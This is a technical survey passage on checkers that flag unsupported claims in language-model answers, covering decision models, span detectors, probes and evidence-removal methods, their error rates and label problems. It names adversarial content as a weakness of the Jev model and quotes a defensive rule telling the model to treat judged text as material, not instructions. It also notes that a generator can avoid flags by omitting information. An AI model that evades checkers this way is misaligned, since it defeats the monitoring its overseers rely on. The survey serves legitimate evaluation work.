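A decision model picks one of several fixed verdicts, gives a probability for each, and writes no text. TypeSafe released one of the first, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Just Ask Jev*. A request contains the material to judge, called the state, and any number of questions about it. A question can ask for the probability of "yes", or for probabilities over a set of named options or the levels of a scale. Jev answers all the questions in one call, each independently of the others.

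For the library, the state would be the notice and the summary, with one question for each claim. The options "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" would give the same distinction as an entailment model. TypeSafe trains Jev by reinforcement learning, aiming for answers given a probability of 80% to be right 80% of the time. Tests of confidence scores are needed to show whether decision models achieve this.

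The clearest advantages of decision models are speed and price. Liu, Xue and colleagues compared five of them with gpt-6-sol. The decision models answered in 0.22 to 0.62 seconds on average and cost 0.5% to 10% as much as gpt-6-sol. The cheapest, pplx, checked the 2,675 RAGTruth responses for nine cents. Its balanced accuracy was almost identical to gpt-6-sol's, although the two made different kinds of mistakes.

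Guo and colleagues used Jev to look for ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including unsupported claims. Tailoring a generic question to the benchmark raised the AUROC by only 0.006 on average, so a builder needn't spend long on the wording. Supplying some kinds of missing context helped much more. Jev's AUROC for spotting leaked secrets rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when the state included the list of secrets, though a deployed monitor would rarely have such a list. When checking text against evidence, the corresponding reference would be the notice itself. TypeSafe lists indirect meaning and adversarial content among Jev's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues began every question with a reminder that the state was material to judge, not instructions.

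A decision model can't explain an unexpected verdict. An operator can ask it follow-up questions, such as whether the date is wrong, but has to think of them in advance.

### Detectors that label words or spans

A span detector marks the unsupported words in an answer without first splitting the answer up. It takes the evidence, the question and the whole answer as input, and outputs the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported. Software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold into a span.

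LettuceDetect, a widely used detector of this kind, was trained on the marked spans in RAGTruth and comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a token-level pipeline for live systems that also works without an LLM judge. HaluGate comes from the team that makes a tool for routing requests between language models.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) write in *Grounding Probes* that detectors such as LettuceDetect rely on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never stated. In their tests, the larger LettuceDetect model had an AUROC of 0.897 on text generated from structured records, where unsupported values tend to stand out, but only 0.746 on summaries.

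### Probes on a second model

Inside a language model, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Earlier probes used the activations of the generator, so a change of generator made them useless, and they couldn't work with a commercial model that hides its activations. Rathmayr and colleagues attach the probe to a separate model, the observer, which processes the finished text and generates nothing:

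1. The observer receives the evidence, the question and the answer in one pass.
2. Software takes the activations from a layer near the middle, keeps only those for the answer's tokens, and averages them into one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.
3. It rescales the list and compresses it to 512 numbers.
4. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

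In symbols, with **x** for the 512 numbers, **w** for the weights, *b* for a constant and σ for the function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1:

P(unsupported) = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

The weights were fitted on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. They had to be limited, by the compression or some other means, for the probe to work well on new examples. Without a limit, the probe on the largest observer ranked its training examples almost perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 0.801 on new ones, compared with 0.894 with a limit.

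One probe served all six generators in RAGTruth. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one generator out of the training data, its results changed by no more than about 0.02. But a different observer needs a new probe, and loading the same observer at a different numerical precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. On a second benchmark, HaluEval, results ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, but only from 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The probe outputs a single number for the whole answer, so it would probably give the library summary a high score without showing that late fees were the problem.

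*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) uses 18 hand-designed signals instead of averaged activations. These include how strongly each part of the model attends to the source while it processes the answer, and whether that attention fades towards the end. One signal is the score from a separate, ready-made checker rather than an activation. Across seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC on RAGTruth stayed between 0.814 and 0.837, so a small model seems to be enough for this method.

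The model did less well on unfamiliar data. On LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues had kept out of training, its balanced accuracy was 5.1 to 7.9 points below MiniCheck's. They attribute this to document length, because they cut their training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. They predict that retraining on longer documents would close most of the gap. Their results for each RAGTruth generator are not good evidence that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on which generator wrote the text, because their data had no generator labels and they created the groups artificially.

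### Removing the evidence

If a sentence really comes from the evidence, it should become harder to predict when the evidence is gone. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests this idea on individual sentences. An ordinary language model, the scorer, computes how probable each token of the finished answer is, first with the evidence in its input and then without it. The score for a sentence is the average change:

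gap = average over tokens of [log p(token, with evidence) − log p(token, without evidence)]

A small gap counts as suspicious. The method needs labelled examples only to choose the threshold, and just two passes through the scorer. Further passes, each with one chunk of the evidence removed, reveal which chunk the sentence depends on most. Software can show that chunk to a reviewer as the likely source.

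Suppose "It will reopen in June" is five tokens, and the notice raises the probability of "reopen" from 0.1 to 0.6 and that of "June" from 0.08 to 0.9, lowers that of "will" from 0.5 to 0.3, and leaves the other two unchanged. The differences in natural logarithms are 1.79, 2.42 and −0.51, so the gap is 3.70 ÷ 5 = 0.74. The sentence as a whole clearly depends on the notice and would probably pass, even though the notice made the one faulty word, "will", less likely.

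The method measures dependence on the evidence, which isn't quite the same as support. Bouke points out that an unsupported sentence's score can still change when the evidence is removed, if both are on the same topic. The promise about late fees might go undetected for that reason, since a notice about extended loans makes it more plausible. A supported sentence's score can also change little if the scorer can predict the fact without the evidence, or if several chunks repeat the fact and only one is removed.

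Three annotators looked at 120 supported sentences and the chunks it returned for them. They judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

### Results on the same data

Published figures for these checkers come from different test sets, so most of them can't be set side by side. Two of the 2026 papers ran several kinds on identical inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues used 2,700 RAGTruth responses and asked for one verdict on each whole response:

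| Checker | AUROC | F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | Not comparable |
| LLM judge (3-billion-parameter Qwen) | 0.661 | 0.239 | Not comparable |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe, 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Larger probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

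LettuceDetect had higher F1 scores than the probes at the default threshold of 0.5, despite its lower AUROC. Averaging LettuceDetect's score with the probe's worked better than using either alone, probably because the two make mistakes on different texts. The probe's biggest advantage was on summaries, where LettuceDetect was weakest.

Rathmayr and colleagues caution that they timed MiniCheck on an older graphics card and the judge on another machine, and that they gave the judge a single untuned prompt, so its score is a minimum for what that model could do. They also warn against comparing their AUROCs with those in earlier papers, which tested one generator at a time. The generators in RAGTruth produce unsupported content in 9% to 56% of responses, so a probe could raise its pooled AUROC merely by giving higher scores to the worse generators. The larger probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to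 0.857 when it is calculated separately for each of the six generators and then averaged.

The probes and LettuceDetect also had an advantage because, unlike MiniCheck and the judge, they were trained on RAGTruth's training examples. Singh and colleagues split the RAGTruth data into training and test sets themselves, so their results don't belong in this table either. Their scores would be too high if responses to the same source document ended up in both sets.

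Bouke compared checkers on individual sentences and kept each source document entirely in the training part or the test part. The table gives AUROCs on three datasets. TofuEval consists of meeting summaries and RAGBench of short answers to questions. Compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per sentence, for the versions where Bouke states it:

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench | Compute |
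|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 | – |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 717 |
| LLM judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 20,376 |
| Evidence removal, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, two passes | 0.717 | – | – | 429 |
| Evidence removal, 14-billion-parameter scorer, two passes | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
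| Evidence removal, 14-billion-parameter scorer, all passes and a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 17,897 |

Bouke warns against pairing the small scorer's low compute use with the large scorer's accuracy, as if one scorer had both. Evidence removal in its full form used about 25 times as much compute as MiniCheck and was less accurate on all three datasets. The reason to use evidence removal is that its low-compute version can serve an operator who has no suitable trained checker. Bouke left out LettuceDetect because its published weights were trained on RAGTruth's training data.

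On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored 0.831 in Bouke's study, which gave it sentences, and 0.663 in Rathmayr and colleagues' study, which gave it whole responses. The samples also differed, but the length of the input is the most likely reason for the gap, because MiniCheck's synthetic training claims averaged 12 to 19 words, about one sentence. A builder who uses MiniCheck should split the answer into sentences first.

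A fair comparison also requires giving every checker the evidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested several detectors on questions about scientists. Probes on the generator's activations had AUROCs of 0.569 to 0.657, and methods based on the generator's uncertainty reached at most 0.580. MiniCheck reached 0.809 in one configuration and 0.987 in another, but it was the only method with access to the scientists' profiles. These results are a good reason to use evidence when it exists, but they give little reason to think MiniCheck is a better design than a probe.

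### Matching the checker to the need

A small trained checker is a sensible place to start for a system that already splits its output into sentences. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck came within 0.022 of the judge's AUROC with about 4% of the compute. On meeting summaries the gap was 0.093, so the operator still has to test the checker on their own kind of text. Decision models are the natural alternative if the evidence can go to an outside provider, and a judge is worth the extra compute when someone will read its reasons.

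| Need | Suitable kinds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Span detectors and probes (under 0.2 seconds); decision models (0.22 to 0.62 seconds) | The times come from different hardware; checkers that write full reports can take half a minute |
| Explanation | LLM judges; trained checkers that write a justification; evidence removal, for a likely source passage | A written reason can be wrong, and the passage is only a candidate |
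| Location of the error | Span detectors, for words; checkers that report on each sentence; any checker that receives one claim at a time | The probes here give one score for the whole answer |
| Private data | Entailment models, small trained checkers, span detectors, probes and evidence removal, all on the operator's own machines | Hosted judges and decision models send the evidence to a provider; open-weight versions can avoid this |
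| Independence from the generator | Every kind described here, since each needs only the finished text | Probes on the generator's own activations lack this; any checker needs a new test when the generator changes |

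## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

Every kind of checker makes mistakes. To measure how often, a tester runs the checker on examples that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported, then compares its answers with the labels. The resulting score is easy to misread, because the same score can come from very different mistakes and some of the labels may be wrong.

### The four counts

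Comparing verdicts with labels gives four counts:

| | Checker flags it | Checker doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsupported | Caught (C) | Missed (M) |
| Labelled supported | False alarm (F) | Passed (P) |

The basic error measures are shares of these:

- miss rate = M ÷ (C + M)
- false-alarm rate = F ÷ (F + P)
- precision of flags = C ÷ (C + F)

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, misleads when one kind of item is rare. If 2% of responses are faulty, a checker that never flags anything is 98% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the two kinds of item equal weight:

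balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

A checker that never flags anything now scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of unsupported items that the checker catches (1 − miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker that flags everything doesn't earn a high F1. Precision depends on the share of unsupported items in the test set, so F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) do too. Scores from test sets with different shares therefore aren't comparable.

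Liu, Xue and colleagues ran Perplexity's decision model, pplx, and OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on the same 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Of these, 943 were faulty, meaning that annotators had marked at least one unsupported span. The published error rates work out to roughly these counts:

| | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 646 | 887 |
| Missed | 297 | 56 |
| False alarms | 55 | 499 |
| Passed | 1,677 | 1,233 |
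| Miss rate | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Precision of flags | 92% | 64% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The two models have the same balanced accuracy, but pplx misses nearly a third of the faulty responses and rarely flags a sound one, while gpt-6-sol misses few faulty responses and flags more than a quarter of the sound ones. pplx has the higher macro-F1, but that isn't enough to choose between them. Someone checking medical leaflets might accept hundreds of false alarms to avoid 240 more misses, but someone with only one part-time reviewer couldn't check that many flagged responses.

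Both rates also depend on the threshold, which was a probability of 0.5 here. Lowering it would make pplx flag more, but would also cause more false alarms.

### Five kinds of error

The RAGTruth comparison was one part of a larger study. Liu, Xue and colleagues assembled 9,852 test items from six datasets and treated five kinds of error as separate yes/no tasks:

- Factual contradiction: the response conflicts with established facts about the world.
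- Factual fabrication: it presents something invented, unverifiable or exaggerated as fact.
- Context inconsistency: it conflicts with the supplied source or adds something the source doesn't support.
- Logical inconsistency: it contradicts itself.
- Instruction inconsistency: it breaks an explicit instruction, such as a word limit.

Only context inconsistency is a check against evidence in the sense used here. Five decision models and gpt-6-sol received the same material and the same written criterion for each task, and each returned a probability that the error was present. The figures below are balanced accuracies in per cent:

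| Error | jev | d1 | clef | pplx | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Factual fabrication | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Context inconsistency | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Logical inconsistency | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

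A checker's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. OpenAI's decision model, gpt-6-luna, was the best of the six at spotting fabrications and the worst at checking against a source, where it flagged about 70% of the sound responses. The type of mistake can also change with the task. TypeSafe's jev missed about half of the contradictions that the dataset's makers had inserted into documents, but when it checked whether responses followed instructions, its mistakes were mostly false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that complied.

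The study also tested the models' confidence and ways of combining them, which later sections take up.

### What a flag is worth

On RAGTruth, 92% of pplx's flags were correct. That share would probably be lower in use, because 35% of the RAGTruth responses were faulty and most deployed systems produce faulty responses less often.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses and 100 of them contain an unsupported claim. With the error rates above, pplx catches about 68 of the 100 and misses about 32. It also wrongly flags 3.2% of the 900 sound responses, which is about 29. That makes about 97 flags, of which 70% are right. gpt-6-sol catches about 94 and misses about 6, but it wrongly flags 28.8% of the 900, or about 259. Of its 353 or so flags, 27% are right. The same calculation for all six models gives:

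| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Faulty responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 97 | 70% | 32 |
| clef | 60% | 3% | 67 | 60% | 60 |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 122 | 48% | 41 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 209 | 38% | 21 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 353 | 27% | 6 |
| gpt-6-luna | 2% | 70% | 728 | 13% | 2 |

Now suppose the operator improves the system until only 20 responses in 1,000 are faulty. pplx gives about 45 flags, of which 30% are right, and gpt-6-sol gives about 301, of which 6% are right. These percentages are lower than before, although the checkers are no worse, because there are fewer faulty responses to find and slightly more sound ones to flag by mistake.

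In general, if b is the share of responses that are faulty (the base rate), m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate:

precision of flags = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

A reader can use the same numbers to work out how much one verdict should change their mind. A flag multiplies the odds that a response is faulty by (1 − m) ÷ f, which is about 21 for pplx and 3.3 for gpt-6-sol. A pass, meaning no flag, multiplies the odds by m ÷ (1 − f), which is about a third for pplx and a twelfth for gpt-6-sol. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a fault when it comes from pplx, but weak evidence when it comes from gpt-6-sol. A pass is much more reassuring from gpt-6-sol than from pplx. At a base rate of 10%, a response that pplx passes still has a 3.5% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.9% for one that gpt-6-sol passes.

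The calculation needs a base rate and error rates for the same unit, either single claims or whole responses. Xu and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews and found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of Overviews contained at least one such claim. False alarms add up too: if a checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, independently of one another, a fully supported answer with 13 claims has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The rates in the table are for whole responses, so they don't apply to single claims.

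### Whether the error rates carry over

All of this assumes that the checker makes mistakes on the operator's responses at the same rates as on the test set. Liu, Xue and colleagues broke down their RAGTruth results by the kind of fault, and the shares caught vary a lot:

| Faulty responses with | Number | Caught by pplx | Caught by gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marked span | 590 | 57% | 91% |
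| Two marked spans | 206 | 81% | 99% |
| Three or more | 147 | 96% | 99% |
| At least one evident error | 866 | 71% | 95% |
| Only subtle errors | 77 | 42% | 78% |

A better generator will probably make fewer and subtler errors in each response, and pplx tends to miss such responses. If every faulty response in the example above had a single unsupported span, pplx would miss about 43 of the 100 instead of 32. Upgrading the generator could therefore reduce the number of faulty responses while raising the checker's miss rate.

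The results by generator support the same conclusion. pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% on responses from Llama-2 and Mistral, but 54% on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At 54%, the share of faulty responses it flagged was only 8 percentage points higher than the share of sound ones. The GPT responses may include few faulty ones, which would make the 54% imprecise, but the gap is too large to ignore. For gpt-6-sol, the figures stayed between 78% and 81%. pplx also did better on text written from structured data (86%) than on summaries (72%).

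### Whether the labels are right

A checker's measured error rate is how often it disagrees with the labels. In *RAGTruth* (2024), which introduced the dataset, two annotators marked each response independently and agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. That agreement is respectable, but two annotators can agree because both missed the same thing.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the same 2,675 responses. A language model judged each one, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 cases where its label differed from the original. The final labels contained 1.68 times as many faulty cases as the original ones.

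Under those labels, about 1,580 responses would be faulty. pplx flagged only about 700, so it would have missed at least 56% of the faulty responses even if every flag was right. Many of gpt-6-sol's 499 false alarms could be correct flags. The two models would no longer look evenly matched.

The new labels aren't neutral, because Yu and colleagues made them partly to test their own checker and reviewed only the cases that a language model had picked out, plus a spot check of 70 others. Some of the difference may also come from a stricter reading of the sources. Still, an earlier relabelling of 408 of the responses, with two independent annotators, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Differences in judgment are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, so the original annotators probably overlooked many spans.

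Labels can be wrong in the other direction as well. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in a later version of LLM-AggreFact. They looked for bad labels in four steps:

1. Four language models gave a verdict and a reason for each example.
2. The researchers kept the examples where at least one model disagreed with the label, about 40% of the total.
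3. Three LLM judges assessed whether the dissenting reasons were complete, coherent and justified. Only 344 examples passed all three.
4. Two of the researchers read each of the 344, which took about four minutes per example.

They concluded that 117 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong in the remaining 68. Most of the examples they corrected or removed had been labelled unsupported. In one dataset of news summaries, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 and the number of supported ones rose from 47 to 62. A checker that correctly passed the summaries wrongly labelled unsupported would have been scored as missing errors.

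Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks. They had already discarded about 42% of the examples as unverifiable, and they didn't inspect the ones where all four models agreed with the label.

### Claims with no single right label

The ambiguous examples fall into four main groups, plus 2.5% that fit none of them. The library examples below are invented:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Library example |
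|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document leaves something out or only hints at it | 37.7% | The summary names the county, but the notice says only "the county" |
| Linguistic: the wording allows more than one reading | 29.6% | "Will reopen in June" for "is expected to reopen in June" |
| Knowledge: the verdict needs a fact from outside the document | 20.1% | The summary says that the library closes on a Tuesday |
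| Numerical: the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable | 10.1% | The summary says £240,000 and the notice says £239,600 |

Claim 2 from the library summary fits best under linguistic ambiguity, because "will reopen" can be a forecast or a commitment. The ambiguity isn't contextual, because the notice gives the information about reopening. One benchmark might label the claim supported and another unsupported. A checker that treats such claims consistently would then lose points on one of the two benchmarks.

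An operator can remove this ambiguity by choosing the strict or the lenient reading and giving the annotators and the checker the same rule. If their rules differ, the test will mostly measure that difference. In their prompt for RAGTruth, Liu, Xue and colleagues told models to accept reasonable paraphrases and inferences, which leaves claim 2 about as ambiguous as before.

### How corrected labels changed a ranking

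The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine models on the original labels, with a macro-F1 of 73.4. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, it ranked fifth with 81.2. Every model's score rose, but MiniCheck gained only 7.8 points, compared with 12.7 for OpenAI's o1.

MiniCheck's fall may be overstated. Seo and colleagues changed a label only where at least one of four language models disagreed with it. They left those four out of the ranking, but other language models probably make many of the same judgments and would gain from the same corrections. A wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in place. MiniCheck also tied with one general-purpose model and finished half a point behind the one in fourth place, so its exact rank means little. Still, the label errors were large enough to reorder models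 a few points apart.

Tests on the corrected set also showed that adding examples to the prompt raised the scores of 11 of 12 language models. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each possible verdict, and gave the same nine to every model. GPT-4o's score rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1's rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. Four other sets of examples, written in the same way and tried on four of the models, worked about as well.

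Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single example helped some judges and hurt others. Nine examples that cover every verdict show the boundaries between verdicts better than one can, which may explain the difference. The choice of examples probably matters too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave a judge three examples that it had previously got wrong, and its F1 barely changed.

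MiniCheck was weakest on claims that take several steps to verify. On the LLM-AggreFact examples it scored 82.0, not far behind the 85.4 scored by o1 with examples in the prompt. On Hover, where a claim combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 74.9 against o1's 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, it scored 59.3 against 75.1. The county's £120,000 in the library summary is a very mild case, with only two facts to combine.

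Better training data closed part of the gap. Seo and colleagues had a language model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it, answer the question from another article, and repeat. They turned the resulting chains of facts into claims, and made unsupported versions by removing a source document or changing a detail. Adding 25,200 of these examples to an 8-billion-parameter model's training data raised its score on Hover from 75.6 to 81.0 and on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0. The weakness and most of the improvement would not have been visible in an average over easy and hard claims.

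### Labels made by a language model

Having a strong model label the test set saves money on human labels, but it can inflate a checker's score. Chen and colleagues measured this on their benchmark, TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 answers from three language models. People labelled every sentence. They also had a language model label the answers, then scored the same checkers against both sets of labels. A judge with examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels and 0.69 against the human ones. A checker trained on human labels dropped much less, from 0.71 to 0.66.

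The model's labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time. The judge looked excellent because it made the same mistakes as the labelling model. Readers should therefore check who or what made the labels when an LLM judge has a very high score.

People find the work difficult too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were about 77% accurate, rising to 89% when two agreed. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each sentence and dropped the least reliable annotators partway through.

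### Whether results transfer between benchmarks

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a detector's score depends as much on the benchmark as on the detector, because benchmarks differ in where their texts come from, which failures they count, and whether they label words, sentences or whole answers.

Where the errors come from makes an especially large difference to a checker's score. In HaluEval, a language model wrote wrong answers on request. A model that Chen and colleagues trained on that kind of data reached an F1 of 0.996 there, but the same method reached only 0.67 on RAGTruth questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. Similarly, in Liu, Xue and colleagues' fabrication task, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 94.8% on a dataset into which GPT-4o had inserted single errors, but 63.8% on one with ordinary chatbot answers. Inserted errors are convenient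 because the tester knows where they are, but they seem to be much easier to find.

Every checker that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ also did worse when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters than when it was under 1,000. The plain LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and the trained checker's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. An operator with long documents therefore can't rely on a score from a benchmark of short ones.

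*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four sets of claims written by people. The models ranged from random guessing and simple word-matching programs to the two top systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, which had to find evidence as well as judge it. Sanctuary scored highest on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, it scored 0.31, slightly below random guessing.

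A much simpler program scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck using only the words of each claim, without any evidence. The wording of the claims is evidently a good clue to their labels, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean that a system can compare a claim with a source. A tester can check for this problem by running the checker with the evidence removed. If the score hardly drops, the test isn't measuring whether the evidence supports the claims.

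Much of the failure came from the search for evidence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 19 points less accurate on ClimateCheck with the passages it had retrieved than with no passages. Replacing the retrieved passages with evidence that annotators had chosen raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. A checker that receives the generator's own documents avoids some of these search failures, so these results probably overstate how badly the judging step alone would transfer. They are a good reason to test the search and the judging separately.

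The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims checked against web pages, Sanctuary was more accurate than AIC CTU (71% against 61%), but AIC CTU was far ahead on the competition's official score, which also measures the quality of the evidence. Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps under about five points as noise from the labels. By that standard, many published improvements in checkers are too small to distinguish from noise.

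*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and also found that results depended on the task and the generator. Most of those detectors use signals from the generator rather than a separate source, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the checkers described here.

### Testing on one's own outputs

The most useful test set is a sample of the operator's own responses, each with the evidence saved alongside it. A random sample is inefficient when faults are rare, since 1,000 responses at a base rate of 2% contain only about 20 faulty ones. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. Suppose a checker has flagged 970 of 10,000 responses:

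1. Annotators label 200 of the flagged responses, chosen at random, without seeing the checker's verdicts. They find that 140 are faulty, so the precision of flags is about 70%, and the checker has caught about 679 faulty responses.
2. They label 400 of the 9,030 unflagged responses in the same way and find 14 faulty ones, or 3.5%. That suggests about 316 misses.
3. The estimated miss rate is 316 ÷ (679 + 316), or about 32%, and the base rate is about 10%.

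At four minutes each, the 600 responses would take one annotator 40 hours, and a second annotator would double that. The precision estimate is fairly good, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. The miss rate is much less certain because it is based on 14 responses. Allowing only for chance in that number, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 43%. To narrow the range, annotators would have to read many more responses that the checker passed, nearly all of which would be fine.

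## Why checkers fail, by accident and under attack

A labelled sample shows how often the checker is wrong. The operator then has to find out why, because a better checker fixes only some of the causes. As described in the section on measurement, multi-step claims and ambiguous labels explain some errors, but many have other causes.

### Evidence that is false or out of date

If the search index still holds a notice that the council has since replaced, the checker passes a summary with the old closing date, and neither the verdict nor the score shows the error. A labelled test set won't reveal it either, because annotators who work from the saved evidence will agree with the checker.

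Complaints from readers can be signs that the saved evidence is wrong, as can two documents in the collection that give different dates for the same event. An operator can also have someone check a few dozen passed claims independently, by phoning the library if necessary. This is slow, but it finds false claims that the saved evidence supports, which no comparison with that evidence can do.

To prevent errors caused by outdated evidence, an operator can store each document's publication date, withdraw a document when a newer version replaces it, and search again before checking anything that changes often, such as prices or opening hours. A recent date doesn't guarantee current information, since a page can get a new date when someone fixes its layout, and a recent article can repeat an old figure. If the evidence was never true, there may be no corrected version, and only a separate source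 will help.

### Relevant passages that the search missed

When the search misses a supporting passage, the checker flags a claim that the full collection would support. This usually shows up as many "not mentioned" verdicts and few "contradicted" ones on a single topic or type of document. To confirm the cause, the operator can look for support by hand for 50 flagged claims. If they find it for 30, they should repair the search rather than the checker.

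One remedy that adds little work is to run a second, wider search for only the flagged claims. As with any new search, a pass would no longer show that the original sources support the answer.

### Evidence that covers only part of a claim

Evidence can be on the right topic and still leave out something the claim needs. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) compares this failure with two others in a stress test. Its method measures how far the generator's own activations for the answer lie from a numerical representation of the evidence, and flags the answer if the distance is too large. Although this isn't a separate checker, the stress test is useful here because it separates the types of failure.

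The test began with 400 supported answers from each of two datasets: PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical abstracts, and HotpotQA, where an answer draws on two Wikipedia articles. Each answer also appeared in three faulty versions. In the "contradicted" version, a wrong name replaced the right one. In the "retrieval miss" version, the evidence came from the wrong source on a similar topic. In the "partial support" version, key passages were missing, which for HotpotQA meant one of the two articles. The table gives the AUROC for telling each faulty version from the supported one, as a range over four generators:

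| Faulty version | PubMedQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 0.994–0.998 | 0.986–0.993 |
| Retrieval miss | 0.954–0.971 | 0.965–0.976 |
| Partial support | 0.922–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

Partial support was clearly the hardest error to detect on HotpotQA. On PubMedQA, it was the hardest for two generators and slightly easier than a retrieval miss for the other two. The errors were constructed, so all these figures probably overstate performance on real errors.

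In one close call, the answer was that a therapy reduces mortality, but the partial evidence was only that researchers had evaluated the therapy in 100 patients. The distance was 5.9, just above the flagging threshold of about 5.4, compared with 7.8 for the contradicted version and 8.5 for the retrieval miss. The paper lists this flag as a false alarm, although the evidence doesn't support the answer.

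An operator can suspect this cause when errors cluster on claims whose evidence is about the right subject, or when reviewers disagree about those claims. Making the checker quote a passage for each part of the claim helps, because a part without a quotation stands out. But a quotation can be relevant without being sufficient. For the promise of no late fees, a checker could quote the sentence about extended loans, and a hurried reviewer might accept it.

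### Omissions

A claim-by-claim check can't detect omissions because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) puts it, "missing information leaves no output span to inspect". A generator can therefore avoid flags by writing less, and flags do become rarer as summaries get shorter.

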